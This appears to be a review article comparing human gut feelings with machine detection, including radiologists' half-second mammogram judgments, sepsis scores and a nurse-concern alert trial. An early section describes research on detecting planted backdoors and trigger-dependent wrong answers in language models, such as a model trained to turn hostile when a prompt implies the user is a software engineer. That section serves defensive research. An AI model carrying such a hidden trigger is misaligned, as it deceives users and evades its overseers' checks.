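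Tacit knowledge must also affect behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information. Artificially strengthening the distinction changed what models wrote, but without this intervention the links between the probe, the models' judgments and their behaviour were weak. The evidence therefore only partly supports this part of the parallel.

A suspicion can be reasonable even if it relies on surface details. The computing professionals who caught fraudulent emails also started from small oddities, but they then looked for proof. Gemma 2 9B's answers, in contrast, mostly followed the layout even when it was misleading.

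### Unusual processing behind an ordinary answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a separate program to monitor a model's internal processing and flag outputs that were produced in an unusual way, even if they look normal. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022. The idea is appealing because, although people may be unable to check a model's answers to hard questions, they can check its answers to easy ones and record what its processing looks like when it answers those properly.

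To test such a program, researchers need a model whose unusual processing they understand. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) further trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to apply a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For sums, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true answer, so it counts 23 + 45 = 78 as true. Probes could often recover the correct answer from a model's activity even when Bob's name led it to give the wrong one.

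Mallen and colleagues also built a detector from the Mahalanobis distance, using only Alice's easy questions as the normal pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that this was too easy. A detector fitted only to prompts containing "Alice" might flag a prompt because the name is missing, rather than because the model reaches its answer differently. They therefore used 16 names for Alice-like characters and 16 for Bob-like ones, and tested the detectors only on names that were not in their training examples. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks.

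Some of the detectors could use only the trusted examples, as when someone wants to catch a problem the first time it happens. The best of these had a mean AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. Other detectors could also use the test inputs, without labels showing which were Bob's. The best of these gave extra weight to distance along directions in which the test inputs varied more than the trusted examples did. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

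No detector worked across all models and tasks. These are average AUROCs for all the detectors on five of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.488 | 0.528 |

These results are partly explained by training that did not always work. Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob when judging whether one sentence implies another, so detectors had little to find. That doesn't explain the last row, where the models did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently but the detectors still did no better than chance on average. Trying more detectors helped little, since those that read the model's activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Detectors that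 estimated the effect of altering parts of the network were more independent, but a simple combination of the two kinds did no better.

Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. These cases test the central idea, because the output doesn't show that the rule is faulty. On Mistral, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.926 for them, nearly as high as the 0.964 it had where Bob's answer differed from Alice's. This is encouraging, but the detector may be responding to a representation of the kind of person in the prompt rather than to Bob's way of reasoning. The model could form that representation before applying any rule.

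### Whether trusted examples account for an output

A newer method does not look for unusual activity at all. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) check whether examples of normal behaviour can account for an output:

1. Collect a small set of trusted examples, on which the model reaches its answers in the normal way.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its parameters at random.
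3. For each copy, measure the error on every trusted example, and measure how far the copy departs from the original model's answer to the new input.
4. Calculate how closely these two measurements rise and fall together across the copies. A low correlation raises the alarm.

Suppose four copies have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted photo of an aeroplane. If their errors on a new photo are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1. The same nudges worsen both answers, so both probably depend on the same parts of the network. If the errors on the new photo are 2, 3, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0. The model may still have answered "aeroplane", but it seems to have reached that answer in a different way.

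Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden responses that someone has planted in a model. For example, an image classifier may label anything with a small checkerboard pattern as an aeroplane. They rated each defence by the formula

rating = (1 + fall in successful attacks − fall in accuracy on clean images) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by five percentage points scores 0.925. Across 25 combinations of attack and image collection, the new method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. For each detector, however, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating. Someone defending a real model could not do this without knowing which inputs were attacks. The advantage also shrank, to 0.63 against 0.59, when the attacker had tampered with only 0.1% of the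 training data instead of 5%.

The results for language models were stronger. In one test, a small model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. No single word revealed the profession, so the model had to infer it. The new method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best rival method and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance.

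The method takes much more computing than reading a model's activity once, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little computing, then using this method to confirm its alarms. It also needs examples for which someone trusts both the model's answers and how it reached them. The researchers found that the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor.

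Researchers planted nearly all the anomalies in this work. Keenan and colleagues report some early evidence on unfamiliar images, on images altered to fool a classifier and on the quirky models, but the last two are also artificial. Their explanation of why the method works depends on the anomaly being separate from normal processing. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it tends to use parts of the network that those answers don't depend on. Faults that a model picks up in ordinary training need not be separate. A model that has learned to give fever too much weight would use the same processing for the children it judges correctly and those it misjudges. The processing found in the trusted examples would then also explain its mistakes, so the detector would not flag them.

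## People and machines tested on the same cases

An alarm inside a network may have little in common with a person's unease. To compare them, researchers can give people and networks the same cases and check how often each is right, whether they make mistakes on the same cases, or whether they are unsure about the same ones. Breast screening suits this well because radiologists and networks work from the same image, and some radiologists describe a feeling like the family doctors'. A researcher told WBUR (2016) that they often say, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad."

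### Half a second with a mammogram

Karla Evans and colleagues tested this feeling in 2013. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists who saw mammograms (breast X-rays) for a quarter of a second could tell abnormal from normal better than chance, while untrained people could not. In 2016, Evans, Haygood and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in four experiments with 49 breast radiologists, reported in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*.

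In most of the experiments, a radiologist saw an image of one or both breasts for half a second, followed by a white outline. The radiologist then clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated the case from 0 to 100. The tumours were subtle masses and distortions. The researchers left out bright white specks because noticing those so quickly would prove little.

They measured accuracy as

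d′ = *z*(share of abnormal cases flagged) − *z*(share of normal cases flagged)

where *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Guessing gives 0. For single breasts with a tumour, d′ was 1.16, roughly what someone would score by flagging 72% of the abnormal breasts and 28% of the normal ones. The radiologists did not know where the problem was, though. When they saw both breasts, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormal area, and random clicks would have landed there 18% of the time.

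The radiologists also did better than chance when a woman had cancer in one breast and they saw only the other, which had no visible tumour. Their success therefore did not depend only on glimpsing a tumour. Their d′ was 0.59, equivalent to flagging about 62% of these breasts and 38% of those from healthy women.

Evans and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. One was that radiologists notice a mismatch between the two breasts, but they could also do the task when shown only one. The other was that they react to dense tissue, which raises the risk of cancer. Their ratings had almost no correlation with other radiologists' density ratings of the same images (0.06 for single breasts). This doesn't fully exclude density, because density ratings alone could have produced a score about as good as the one for the opposite breast.

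The information seems to be in the fine texture. When the images kept only their fine detail, d′ was 0.97, close to the 1.06 for intact images. With only the coarse patterns, it was 0.26. Tumour-free patches from women with cancer, each about an eighth of a breast, gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches carried independent information, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, giving about 0.9 to 1.1. Radiologists got only 0.59 from a whole tumour-free breast, so either the patches carry largely the same information or half a second is too short for radiologists to use them all.

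*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) tested 23 readers on 200 mammograms, each shown for half a second. Some were older images from women who developed cancer later. Against normal images, the median AUROC was 0.81 for visible cancers, 0.65 for the breast opposite a cancer, and 0.56 for earlier images in which experts could find no sign of cancer even in hindsight. The last result is only slightly better than guessing, but it held when the researchers dropped the two images with the highest ratings.

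More time doesn't seem to strengthen the signal much. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between radiologists who could look for only half a second and radiologists who could look as long as they liked.

The feeling is also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 readers rate the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Only 13 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or above, a common minimum for research. Agreement between different readers was 0.31. Gandomkar and colleagues warn that a radiologist who feels no alarm should keep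 searching, and the Flemish figures for family doctors imply the same.

Nobody proposes screening women this way. In the 2016 experiments that showed both breasts, about half the images showed cancer, compared with about 0.3% of women in real screening. At the screening rate, someone who flagged 72% of the cancers and 28% of the normal cases would be right about once in 130 alarms.

### Networks given the same images

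A machine can't be expected to agree closely with people who disagree with one another, or even with themselves a month later. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) compared a network with 15 people who had no medical training. Over nine sessions, these people rated about 6,500 mammograms and learned after each one only whether it was normal or abnormal. They and the network then judged the same 200 new images, and the people were given half a second per image.

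Other researchers had trained the network to find visible tumours. One version judged the whole image, and a second also used a map of suspicious spots that another network had made. These are their AUROCs against normal images:

| Kind of mammogram | Whole image only | With map of suspicious spots |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cancer | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Subtle cancer | 0.701 | 0.803 |
| No visible tumour (opposite breast, or taken years earlier) | 0.505 | 0.683 |

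Raat and colleagues conclude that networks don't yet match people on the images with no visible tumour. That is fair for the first version of the network, which performed at chance, but doubtful for the second. Nine of the 15 people improved during training, and these nine reached a d′ of 0.57 on those images. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, slightly below the second version's. That version's result may have been luck, because it scored only 0.598 on a much larger set of similar images. The people's skill had mostly faded a week or so later.

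The study also found that, after training, the nine learners' average rating had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the first version's score and 0.32 with the second's, both higher than before training. This is weak evidence that the learners and the machine used the same cues, since the ratings of any two judges who tend to rate cancers above normal breasts will correlate.

A fairer test is to measure the correlation separately within the cancers and within the normal cases. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, did this for 19 radiologists who judged the same 60 cases once in half a second and once in the ordinary way. The correlation between a radiologist's first impression and later verdict was 0.01 among the cancers. It was 0.24 among the normal cases, so first impressions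 may contribute to false alarms. Even the same radiologist's first impression and later verdict seem to rely on largely different information.

The same study combined first impressions with a network's scores on 80 other cases. The average impression of 53 radiologists had an AUROC of 0.76, the network had 0.79, and the two together had 0.88. This suggests that each contained information the other lacked, though combining two noisy judgments can help even when both rely on the same cues, because some of the noise cancels out. The estimates are also rough because there were only 20 cancers. Adding a single radiologist's impressions improved the network's AUROC for 34 of the 53 radiologists, and raised it by about 3% on average.

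Researchers can also train a machine to predict the radiologists' feeling instead of the cancer. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 4,191 mammograms, each seen for half a second, from 13 readers who had done well in earlier tests. A program computed 130 measures of brightness and texture for each image, and a trained model used them to separate the quarter of images that had alarmed readers most from the quarter that had alarmed them least. The model's AUROC was 0.79 overall, and 0.83 for images from women who showed no sign of cancer at the time but later developed it.

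Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to reproducing the signal, meaning a number that rises and falls with people's unease. But the model's task was easier than that, because the researchers left out the middle half of the images. The model was also weakest on actual cancers (0.69), perhaps because readers were responding partly to the tumour in those images.

### What the risk networks pick up

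Networks that predict future cancer are the closest in purpose to the radiologists' feeling. The best known is Mirai, which estimates a woman's risk over the next one to five years. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that its concordance was 0.76 to 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese tests. Concordance is a measure related to AUROC that also accounts for when the cancer appears. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a concordance of only 0.63 in Mexican women.

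These figures aren't comparable with the radiologists' much lower 0.56, which was for images without visible signs. Some women who develop cancer within a year or two already have a visible tumour, and a network can score well by finding it. *Decoupling Inherent Risk and Early Cancer Signs* (2020) warns against confusing these early signs with inherent risk. Its networks learned different patterns depending on whether their training images showed early cancer, and a network trained on both kinds of image did worse at predicting both short-term and long-term risk.

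Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, examined what Mirai's features respond to. They cut mammograms into small patches, grouped the patches that Mirai represents similarly, and identified which groups were associated with cancer in the next five years. Some contained dense tissue, complicated line patterns or scattered specks of calcium. Others contained mostly skin markers or the metal clips that doctors leave after a biopsy. Women who have needed a biopsy are at higher risk, so a clip is linked to risk even though it gives no information about the tissue around it.

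The patches linked to cancer were also more common in dense breasts and in older women. Radiologists' half-second ratings had almost no relation to density, so the overlap between people and Mirai seems partial. Jia and colleagues show which information Mirai's features contain, but its final score may depend on different information.

A second difference concerns symmetry. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified model that uses only the differences between a woman's left and right breasts. It came fairly close to Mirai, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.84 for cancer within a year. Evans's radiologists did not need to compare left and right, though they did better when both breasts belonged to the same woman.

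People and machines may both use fine texture. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) compared ten radiologists with two kinds of network on the same 720 exams, with varying amounts of fine detail blurred away. For soft-tissue tumours, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists found suspicious. These radiologists had as much time as they wanted, whereas Evans's radiologists, who had half a second, used fine detail from all over the breast. The networks may therefore resemble a radiologist's first impression more than the careful reading that follows, though no one has tested this directly.

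A model can be useful without resembling human intuition. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a 2026 study, used the AI model Mirai to identify the 10% of women with the highest predicted one-year risk of breast cancer. The researchers expected to find cancer in about 60 of every 1,000 women it flagged, several times the rate one would expect among women flagged after a half-second look at their mammograms.

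### Mistakes on the same cancers

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency, the measure described at the start, to find out whether two judges fail on the same cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains that when a person and a network are both nearly always right, we can learn little about how either works from the cases both get right, so most of the evidence comes from their few mistakes.

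A recent screening study allows a worked example. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, looked at 119 Swiss women who had been diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a screening that had found none. Three radiologists re-examined the old mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, and agreed on which women they would now call back. A commercial AI system scored the same images from 0 to 100. With 50 as the cutoff for an alarm, the women divide as follows:

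| | AI alarm | No AI alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists would call back | 19 | 18 |
| Radiologists saw nothing | 11 | 71 |

All 119 women turned out to have cancer, so an alarm counts as right and silence as wrong. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 19 + 71 = 90 women, or 75.6%. The radiologists were right about 31.1% and the AI about 25.2%, so if their mistakes were independent, they would agree on

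0.311 × 0.252 + 0.689 × 0.748 = 59.4%

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most it could be:

(0.756 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594) = 0.40

That overlap is substantial, but it need not mean that they used the same method. Some of these tumours were visible on the old image and others probably were not, so any two competent judges would tend to catch and miss the same ones.

Subelack and colleagues take the 11 women whom only the AI flagged as a sign that the system can detect risk where radiologists see nothing. But 11 out of 82 is 13.4%, and the system gives scores of 50 or more to the same share of women without cancer. At this cutoff, its alarms about these women therefore carried no information. The figure for women without cancer comes from the manufacturer, not the Swiss clinics, so the match could be a coincidence.

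Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that the image networks of the time, whatever their design, made very similar mistakes on ordinary photographs, but those mistakes overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance. The same group reported in 2021 that training on far larger image collections often brought networks' mistakes closer to people's, though a clear gap remained. Newer models can still show this gap. The 2025 model of mental rotation, for example, matched people's accuracy but not their mistakes.

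### Doubt copied from people

Researchers can also compare how unsure people and machines are about the same case. The usual training label for a photo is a single word, such as "cat", even when the picture is so blurred that people disagree about it. In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues created a dataset called CIFAR-10H by collecting about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 small photos from CIFAR-10. If 35 of 50 people said "cat" and 15 said "dog", the label became 70% cat and 30% dog.

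They then trained networks to match these percentages. Like Bongard's training on uncertain outcomes, this penalized a network for giving "cat" 99% on such a photo. These networks did better on photos from other collections than networks trained on single labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered images. People's disagreement evidently contained useful information about which categories resemble each other.

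Such a label is only a rough measure of the doubt a person feels. If 35 people are sure they see a cat and 15 are sure they see a dog, the label is the same as if all 50 had been torn between the two. The label also can't show that someone thought none of the ten categories fit, since everyone had to choose one. And where individuals change their answers as often as the radiologists did, some of the disagreement is noise that a machine would do better not to copy.

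### Doctors against sepsis scores

Radiologists and networks see the same picture, but a doctor at the bedside usually has more information than the machine. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a good test because hospitals already use simple scores to look for it. One of them, qSOFA, gives a point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The alternative is the doctor's overall impression, known as clinical gestalt. *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* notes that this impression is available immediately, while some scores can't be calculated until blood tests come back.

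In a 2024 study by Sarah Knack and colleagues, doctors at an emergency department in Minneapolis rated how likely sepsis was in 2,484 critically ill patients, starting about 15 minutes after each patient arrived. Their first ratings had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on the patients' early data and less than 0.7 for the standard scores, including qSOFA. The doctors' lead may be somewhat inflated, because whether a patient had sepsis was determined by the diagnosis at discharge and, as in the Spanish study, suspicion can lead to more tests.

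*A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, a Dutch study from 2021, got the opposite result. It compared predictions of death within 31 days for 100 past patients with sepsis. The learned model had an AUROC of 0.85, specialists in internal medicine 0.74, and two standard scores 0.63. The doctors worked from data in the records and never saw the patients.

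These results fit the view that doctors' advantage lies in what they can observe. In *Does trusting your doctor's gut feeling lead to better care?* (Colino, 2024), Mohammad Ghassemi, who studies medical decisions, says clinicians notice things that machines often aren't given, such as a patient's posture, facial expression and way of answering questions. As with Dreyfus's argument about bodies, the reply is that the machine lacks inputs that a camera and a microphone might provide.

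*Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* trained a network on photos of faces altered to look ill, then tested it on photos of volunteers before and after an injection that makes people briefly sick. The network had an AUROC of 0.67. It recognised all 19 sick faces but also classified 11 of the 19 healthy ones as sick. A network can therefore detect some signs of illness in a face, but not nearly well enough to replace a doctor looking at the patient. Because the network had so few real photos to learn from, the study is a weak test of what a camera could add.

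The reply about inputs is probably right, but the two sepsis studies can't confirm it, because they differ in their patients and in what the doctors had to predict. A better experiment would have doctors judge the same patients with and without seeing them, and give a model the same two sets of information. The mammogram studies suggest that inputs are only part of the explanation. In those studies the person and the network had the same image, but their judgments still differed enough that combining them was more accurate than using either one alone.

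### Images that fool only one side

The clearest evidence that machines use different cues than people do comes from adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to change a network's answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photo that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel very slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. The photo looked unchanged to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

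Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the faint patterns that fool a network are often useful for classifying images. They altered photos so that a network would give a chosen wrong answer, relabelled each photo with that answer, and trained a new network on the result. A picture that anyone would call a dog might carry the label "cat". The new network still did well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photos, so the patterns must help to tell cats from dogs, even though people don't notice them. Mirai's clips are a cruder example, since they predict cancer but aren't part of the disease.

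People can sometimes tell how a machine will misclassify an image. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) used images that look like abstract patterns or television static, which networks had confidently classed as familiar objects. They asked people to guess which of two labels a machine had chosen. In their first experiment, people picked the machine's label about 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers re-examined this work in 2020 and found that the agreement was much weaker and more variable, and depended heavily on the choice of images and alternative labels.

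Later work found that even changes people can hardly see have a small effect on their judgments. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a photo, one of them changed to make networks see a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose that version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. People are therefore somewhat sensitive to changes that overturn a network's answer, though their guesses shift only slightly.

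Guessing which label a machine gave an image is also a different task from judging what the image shows. Someone who picks "robin" over "bagel" for coloured static still knows that it isn't a picture of a robin. The networks that originally mislabelled such images did so with near-total confidence, and nothing in their answers distinguished the static from a photograph of a bird.

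## Hospital trials of alerts built from nurses' concern

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is a warning system developed for American hospitals. Unlike the networks in these comparisons, whose outputs were based on a picture or a patient's record, it uses nurses' behaviour to show the rest of the team which patients the nurses seem worried about. In a large randomised trial, fewer patients died on the units that used it. Few hospital warning systems have achieved this, so it matters how CONCERN works and how much of the result comes from the nurses.

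### From a nurse's worry to a coloured score

Nurses often recognise by intuition that a patient is getting worse, according to Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. Getting others to notice is a separate problem. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, explain that electronic records have nothing so visible, and that colleagues rarely read the comments nurses type beside individual readings. Other researchers have had nurses enter a score for their worry, but this adds to the paperwork. CONCERN infers the worry from what nurses record anyway:

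1. A worried nurse behaves differently. She may check the patient more often than the rules require, add comments, give a medicine that the patient takes only as needed, or hold back a scheduled one.
2. Software counts these actions over the past 12 hours and separates those at common times of day from those at uncommon times. It ignores the readings themselves, so a heart rate of 60 and a heart rate of 160 each count as one entry. It also searches nursing notes for 21 kinds of content, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern.
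3. A model trained on past hospital stays weighs the counts by how often similar patterns came before death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or an emergency call to the hospital's rapid response team.
4. Every hour, the patient gets a green, yellow or red score, which nurses and doctors see in their patient lists. They can click on it to find out which factors produced it.

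Comments about oxygen show why the counts can be more informative than the readings. Nurses said they often write these comments when they have to keep turning up a patient's oxygen to hold the patient's blood oxygen steady. The reading stays normal while the patient gets worse, so a system based only on the reading would miss the decline. The number of these comments was consistently a strong signal. The number of breathing-rate entries was too, probably because breathing rate is the one vital sign that nurses usually have to measure by hand.

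The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), set the cutoffs so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. At a typical moment, a ward of 30 patients would have at most one red score and six or seven yellow ones. Rossetti and colleagues call yellow arguably the most important colour, because it marks patients whose risk has risen but who are not yet visibly deteriorating.

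This design avoids the difficulty that defeated Simon's plan to catalogue experts' cues, because the nurse never has to say what she noticed and the software works without that information.

### Prediction from charting alone

Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with two widely used scores, MEWS and NEWS, on past records from two hospital systems. Both add up points for abnormal vital signs, much as Cowan thought people accumulate discrepancies. With all three scores in one statistical model, patients with a red CONCERN score deteriorated at 6.7 times the rate of those with a green one. A high MEWS score multiplied the rate by only 1.7 and a high NEWS score by 1.6.

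That comparison somewhat overstates CONCERN's advantage, because MEWS and NEWS use many of the same vital signs, so each looks weaker when the other is in the model. But a patient who scored high on both would still have only about 2.8 times the rate (1.74 × 1.59), well below 6.7.

The researchers also used likelihood ratios, as in the studies of family doctors, to measure how informative each score was at different times before an event. A red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high MEWS or NEWS score six hours before. The trial protocol describes this as detecting deterioration 42 hours earlier, but the figure comes from comparing the strength of the scores as evidence across many past patients. It doesn't mean that a typical patient's team gets 42 extra hours.

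These tests are also partly circular. The events the models had to predict included calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care, which both happen because somebody is worried. A nurse who is alarmed at noon may chart more at one o'clock and call the team at three. A model that predicts the call from the charting is partly using one result of her alarm to predict another.

Deaths and cardiac arrests are a cleaner test. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used only these outcomes in records of 63,285 intensive care admissions at American hospitals. About 5.4% of the patients died or had a cardiac arrest. The researchers used data from 36 to 12 hours before death, cardiac arrest or discharge to compare three predictors: MEWS, a model that used only how often staff had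 recorded each kind of observation, and a model that combined those frequencies with clinical data.

Their main measure, the F-measure, combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right:

F = 2 × sensitivity × share right / (sensitivity + share right)

For MEWS, this is 2 × 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.36, or 0.16. The figures below are averages over 100 random samples, so the formula doesn't reproduce every row exactly.

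| Information used | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 24% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Frequency of charting | 23% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

A model that used no heart rate or blood pressure readings ranked patients as well as MEWS, a score based on those readings. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so they contained different information. MEWS gave about seven false alarms for each correct one, and the combined model gave about three. The share of alarms that were correct slightly more than doubled in the paper's results, although the increase is given as threefold in its discussion section. The combined model still missed 72% of the patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest.

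It is less clear how much of this reflects nurses' intuition. Staff had recorded heart rate an average of 37.5 times for patients who deteriorated and 24.7 times for the others, but many of the first group were probably known to be gravely ill, and doctors' orders or hospital rules can require frequent checks. The choice of period adds to the problem, since patients about to leave intensive care may have had fewer checks because everyone already knew they were recovering. Wan and colleagues also tested a simpler model than CONCERN. Their model left out the time of day, which helps to show whether a check was unusual.

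They also looked for a characteristic rhythm in the charting by grouping patients whose entries rose and fell in similar ways. Only 3% of the resulting alarms were correct, about the same as for random alarms. Either worry changes how much staff chart but produces no particular rhythm, or roughly one entry an hour is too few to reveal one.

The gain has been similar in other patients. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, a June 2026 study of people treated for heart attacks, found that adding nursing records to a clinical model raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. The paper calls this gain clinically modest.

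### The trial and its correction

Finding out whether patients benefit takes an experiment, so none of this shows that they do. The CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units of two American hospital systems. The researchers randomly assigned whole units either to see the scores or to work as usual, because doctors and nurses who looked after patients in both groups could have applied what they learned from one group to the other.

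NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that 0.55% of patients on the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 stays. In a summary for the website JournalFeed, Liu reports a hazard ratio of 0.64 after adjustment for differences between the patients. At any given point in their stay, patients on CONCERN units were therefore dying at 64% of the rate of the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

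Patients on the CONCERN units were also more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43). The protocol had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes the system should reduce. Because fewer patients died, it is reasonable to think that doctors were transferring patients who needed intensive care, and doing so sooner, but this interpretation was made after the result was known. Liu advises hospitals to make room in intensive care before they adopt such a system.

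The first report also gave an 11.2% shorter stay, with an adjusted ratio of 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93). A 2026 correction changed the ratio to 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026). For the average stay of about six days expected in the protocol, the original ratio means about 13 hours saved and the corrected one about six. At the upper end of the corrected interval, the saving is under an hour and a half.

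The corrected result is also less precise, with an interval twice as wide as the original. Yin and colleagues cite the correction and still describe a lower risk of death and more transfers on the CONCERN units, but they don't give figures for either. The figures above for deaths and transfers come from the first report.

The trial's design does not show which part of the intervention helped. Unlike staff on the other units, staff on the CONCERN units also received about half an hour of training, along with posters and pocket cards about deteriorating patients' scores. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra attention. To test whether nurses' concern produced the benefit, researchers would need another group of units with the same training and coloured display, but with scores calculated from vital signs.

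### Other trials of hospital surveillance

A cut of about a third in deaths is surprising given the record of similar systems. In a September 2026 review, Yin and colleagues found 28 randomised trials of ways to spot deteriorating patients outside intensive care. They sorted the technologies into three kinds: fixed rules that trigger an alert, predictive models that estimate a patient's risk, and devices that monitor patients continuously. The main comparison of deaths under these technologies and under standard care used six trials with 13,716 observations, and the comparison of transfers also used six trials. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than under standard care, and the brackets give the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the review's statistical model.

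| Kind of surveillance | Deaths | Unplanned transfers to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every range includes both a large benefit and a large harm, so the review found no clear effect on deaths for any kind but didn't rule one out. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

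Staff's concern about patients distorted CoMET, one of the trials behind the figures for predictive models. Some beds in the trial had a display of the patient's predicted risk and others did not. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to them into the beds with the display, which could make the display look harmful even if it helped.

The review did not combine CONCERN with the other trials because CONCERN's units included intensive care and it had no separate result for ordinary wards. Leaving it out greatly reduces the totals, since CONCERN alone covered more than four times as many hospital stays as the review's whole comparison of deaths had observations. The review neither confirms nor contradicts CONCERN's result.

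It does give a reason for caution, as do two other reviews from 2026. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* counted 70 reported outcomes of electronic warning systems, of which 14 were earlier warning and six were reduced mortality. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* found five studies that measured deaths, and none showed a significant difference. When most warning systems show no clear effect, a single large success is more likely than usual to be partly due to luck or to the hospitals where it was tried. A second trial of CONCERN in other hospitals would test this better than further analysis of the first.

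### Why an accurate warning may not help

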